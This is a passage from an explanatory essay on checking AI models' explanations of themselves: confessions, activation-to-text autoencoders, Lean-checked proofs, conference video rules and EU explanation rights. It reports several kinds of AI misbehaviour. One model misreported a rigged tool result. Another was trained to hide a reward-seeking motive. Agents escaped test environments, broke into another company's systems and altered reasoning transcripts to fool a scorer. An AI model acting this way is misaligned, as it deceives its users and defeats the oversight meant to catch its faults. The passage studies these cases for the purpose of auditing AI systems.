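Barak and colleagues saw only a small change in cases without misbehavior, which is evidence against this outcome for their model. Other models do confess falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 7 or 8 of 40 questions for each of four traits. Two Qwen models did so on 0 or 1. Testers therefore have to measure each model's false-confession rate.

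A model that rarely confesses falsely might still be judging its transcript as an outsider would. The tester can check this by training a second model to confess in the same way and having it assess the first model's answers. If the second model does equally well, the first model's access to its own activations has not made its confessions more accurate. Barak and colleagues have proposed comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

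To test whether a model can report the causes of its decisions, a tester needs cases that look identical from outside. The tester could train one copy of the bank's model to weigh surnames and another to ignore them, without giving either any practice in confessing to this fault. The tester would then choose applications that both copies refuse in the same words, and ask each copy why it refused. If the model had learned only a manner of confessing, both copies would mention surnames about equally often. If the copy that weighs surnames mentions them much more often, its reports contain information that nobody could get from the transcript. Even then, training might have taught it to describe itself this way separately from how it decides.

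The tester should also find out whether confessions depend on what the model believes its grader rewards. The tester could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards admissions and another that the grader rewards a clean record. If the two copies confess to the same faults at very different rates, a good result in the developer's tests may not hold when the model believes a different answer will score better.

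## Checks that do not rely on the model's own account

Even if a developer trains a model to explain itself well, anyone who reads its confession or two-sided explanation still relies on the model's own account. Other kinds of evidence avoid this. Researchers can read a model's activations, software can check a proof, and a court can make a company show how it reached a decision. These checks verify different things, and very few people can use some of them.

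### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for translating activations into English. An autoencoder is a system that learns to compress something and then restore it. Here the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. The method uses three copies of one language model:

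1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation for one token at one layer. This copy never changes.
2. The verbalizer receives that activation, without the text it came from, and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training adjusts the second and third copies to reduce the rebuilding error, or loss:

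L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. To judge the result, the researchers compare L with V, the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

share of variance explained = 1 − L ÷ V

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the share preserved is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description of under 500 tokens therefore preserves most of what distinguishes one activation from another, but the 20 to 40 percent it loses could include the reason for a particular answer.

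The verbalizer is scored on the rebuilt numbers, not on how convincing a grader finds its explanation, so a smooth paragraph that would suit any activation scores very low. But a description can score well without being true or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the later systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

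To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This stage alone raised the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating an outsider's plausible guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

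### A tool result that the model ignored

In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

The conversation showed that Claude had misreported the tool's result, but not why. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it ran the tool and later used that stored answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Claude registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

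They then examined the same case with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem. The final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's result, but more strongly on the earlier one. This is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence for the claim about deception, which depends on when certain words appeared in descriptions that can be wrong.

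Another way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of it. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break.

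The edit worked about half the time, with Claude ending the line in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were garbled. Even the successes don't prove that Claude had planned the ending, because adding a pattern for "mouse" may just make the word more likely, as injecting "dust" did in Lindsey's experiment.

A second edit avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no odd number for Claude to repeat, so the descriptions had apparently captured something that influenced its choice. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behavior, and the researchers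 could not reproduce it reliably on the public version of Claude.

### When the translator makes things up

The verbalizer is a language model too, and it confabulates. Its description of the activations for the couplet wrongly listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions.

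Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the verbalizer's false claims about the text are easy to catch by checking the original, but that it may also invent claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify. With more training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level, so a high share of variance explained doesn't guarantee that the details are true.

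Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that help separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The researchers could measure these signs only for claims about the input, and they assume the same signs apply to claims about reasoning.

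A verbalizer's descriptions are least reliable about specific details, which an investigator needs more than general themes. If someone used a verbalizer on the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, a description that mentioned credentials and deletion would probably be accurate, but the log already shows that the agent was dealing with both. The verbalizer would be less reliable about whether the agent thought the volume was a test copy.

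A test with a known answer gives some idea of how much the method helps. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a flawed reward model would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this motive. An AI auditor then tried to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, but in under 3% without it, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals.

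The descriptions can also miss things that the model has written openly. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion failed to mention it. If the verbalizer's descriptions don't mention a suspicion, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't have one, and so is the model's own denial.

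Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for such tools is growing because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. For now, the tools' descriptions are most useful as leads. An investigator who reads that a model relied on a stored answer can look for that answer by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did with the answer 491.

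### Who can read a model's activations

Only someone with access to a model's activations can use this method. Anthropic has released the code and trained autoencoders for several downloadable models, and anyone can try them in an online demonstration. But outsiders can't use the method on Claude or GPT-6, because the companies don't give users those models' activations. A customer like Jer Crane would have to ask Anthropic to run it.

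The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session at a single layer would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer sessions, and agents' sessions are often longer. An investigator would have to choose which tokens to describe, and could miss the important ones.

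Even investigators invited by a company may not get this access. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning to work with.

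The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden ones. An independent examination of the activations would have been especially valuable here, but METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Researchers can read a model's activations after an incident only if the company keeps the model available.

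### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics offers a much stronger check, as a result from November 2026 shows. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains the problem through two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, each product likewise takes one number from every row without using a column twice. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. For the permanent, the best known method based on addition and multiplication takes an amount of work that keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that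 no efficient method of this kind exists. This is the conjecture that VP, roughly the formulas that can be built efficiently, differs from VNP, a class that contains VP and the permanent.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP by an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's has 324 files and about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

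In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A reader doesn't need to know whether the author was honest, careful or human, because a model whose proof was convincing but invalid would fail the check. In signaling theory's terms, a formal proof is about as honest as a signal can be, since no amount of effort produces a valid proof of a false statement. The remaining risk is a fault in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had one bug that could have let a false statement through.

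### Proving the right statement

Lean establishes that the formal statement has a proof, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim people care about. Xena, a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A programmer might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

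Lean would expose this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the programmer had accidentally stated the theorem only for n = 4, a case Fermat himself proved, Lean would accept the proof and a careless reader might think it covered every n.

A formal check can also mislead readers when nobody has made a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code came with files that don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but readers who saw "checked in Lean" could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the main theorem.

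Comparing a formal proof's statement with the printed one may also require trusting a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an influential assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. In its paper, Anthropic acknowledges that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Copies of one model may make the same misreading, which is also why a second copy's agreement adds little support to a model's explanation of itself.

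A person can make this comparison without following the proof. For VP ≠ VNP, a mathematician has to read the formal definitions of the permanent and of an efficient computation. The comparison can be slow. Axiom Math's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, for example, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that this theorem is stated correctly is that Lean accepted a proof of it. This is presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

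In principle, anyone with the files can run the check. When Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he finished the job on that.

A Lean proof doesn't show how the model found it. The file would be the same whether the model had the main idea at once or tried thousands of others first. If Claude wrote that an older paper had inspired its proof, that would be an ordinary self-explanation, and Lean could not check it. This matters to a mathematician who hopes to solve a related problem by the same route or wants to credit earlier work, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

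Users of agents could apply the idea to some tasks. Before running an agent's cleanup script, a company could require a machine-checked proof that the script can't touch the live database. The company wouldn't need to know what the agent intended, but it would have to define exactly what counts as touching the database and describe the hosting system accurately enough for the proof to apply. The method is much less useful for checking an agent's explanation after an accident, because nobody has a formal definition of "I guessed" that a program could check.

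### A person who has to explain the work

Some institutions also check whether the people who submit AI-assisted proofs understand them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a 20- to 30-minute video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but not to generate the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission.

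The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The video tests the author's understanding, but it doesn't test whether the proof is correct or show how a model found it. It also gives reviewers a person who vouches for the work. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output needs such a person before anyone has reason to believe it.

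A recorded talk is a fairly weak test, since an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. But an author who doesn't follow the proof must still work harder to give a convincing talk than one who does.

### What a company must disclose

A proof checker can't help a loan applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her, but she may have a legal right to an explanation if she lives in the European Union. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

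The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

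The Court therefore required a causal account of the decision and not just a justification. Its suggestion about different data resembles the prediction test.

The ruling also deals with trade secrets, which companies often cite when refusing to disclose how a system works. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that national laws may not deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Even if the customer never sees the details, someone independent of the company can check them on her behalf. An authority could use the same procedure to examine a reasoning trace that an AI company keeps from its users, if the trace formed part of such a decision.

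This right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the right may not apply if a bank employee seriously reviews each application. It also concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not entitle PocketOS to an explanation of why an agent deleted its data.

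Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill part of this gap. It lets people ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a person made the decision based on the system's output. High-risk uses include assessing credit and filtering job applications.

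Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but its practical effect is now uncertain. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2, 2027. The postponement doesn't name Article 86, but it covers the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any system. Until that is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

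### Whether a model could write the explanation

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, to meet these duties a bank has to explain the procedure it actually applied. The ruling doesn't discuss language models, but its wording counts against asking the model why it refused an application and sending the customer the reply, because the model's answer may be only a plausible guess at that procedure.

The bank can find out more by rerunning the application with one detail changed. Suppose it runs each version 20 times, because the model's answers vary, and gets these results:

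| Change to the application | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Monthly income raised from €2,000 to €2,600 | 18 |
| Surname changed | 9 |

A letter saying only that an income of €2,600 would probably have led to approval would be accurate, but it would conceal that a different surname would have raised her chance of approval from about 5% to 45%. A model could turn the full results into a clear letter, and someone at the bank could compare the letter with the table before sending it. The model would then be explaining the bank's measurements, so it would no longer matter whether it could access its own workings.

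The bank also has a reason to avoid the surname test, since the result could show that it had discriminated. It has less reason to do so if an authority can demand the information or order the test. Serious violations of the right of access can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher. Such a fine is the penalty L that a self-explanation normally lacks, and the bank that pays it can change or replace the model. But a penalty has little effect unless someone complains and the authority has the staff to investigate.

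Smaller organizations may owe explanations of systems they can't inspect. Once Article 86 takes effect for recruitment, the café owner who sorts applications with a chatbot may have to explain the chatbot's part in a rejection. The owner can't read its activations and may never see its reasoning trace. The chatbot could write a letter explaining its reasons in seconds, but the owner would still need the small prediction test for evidence that the letter was true.
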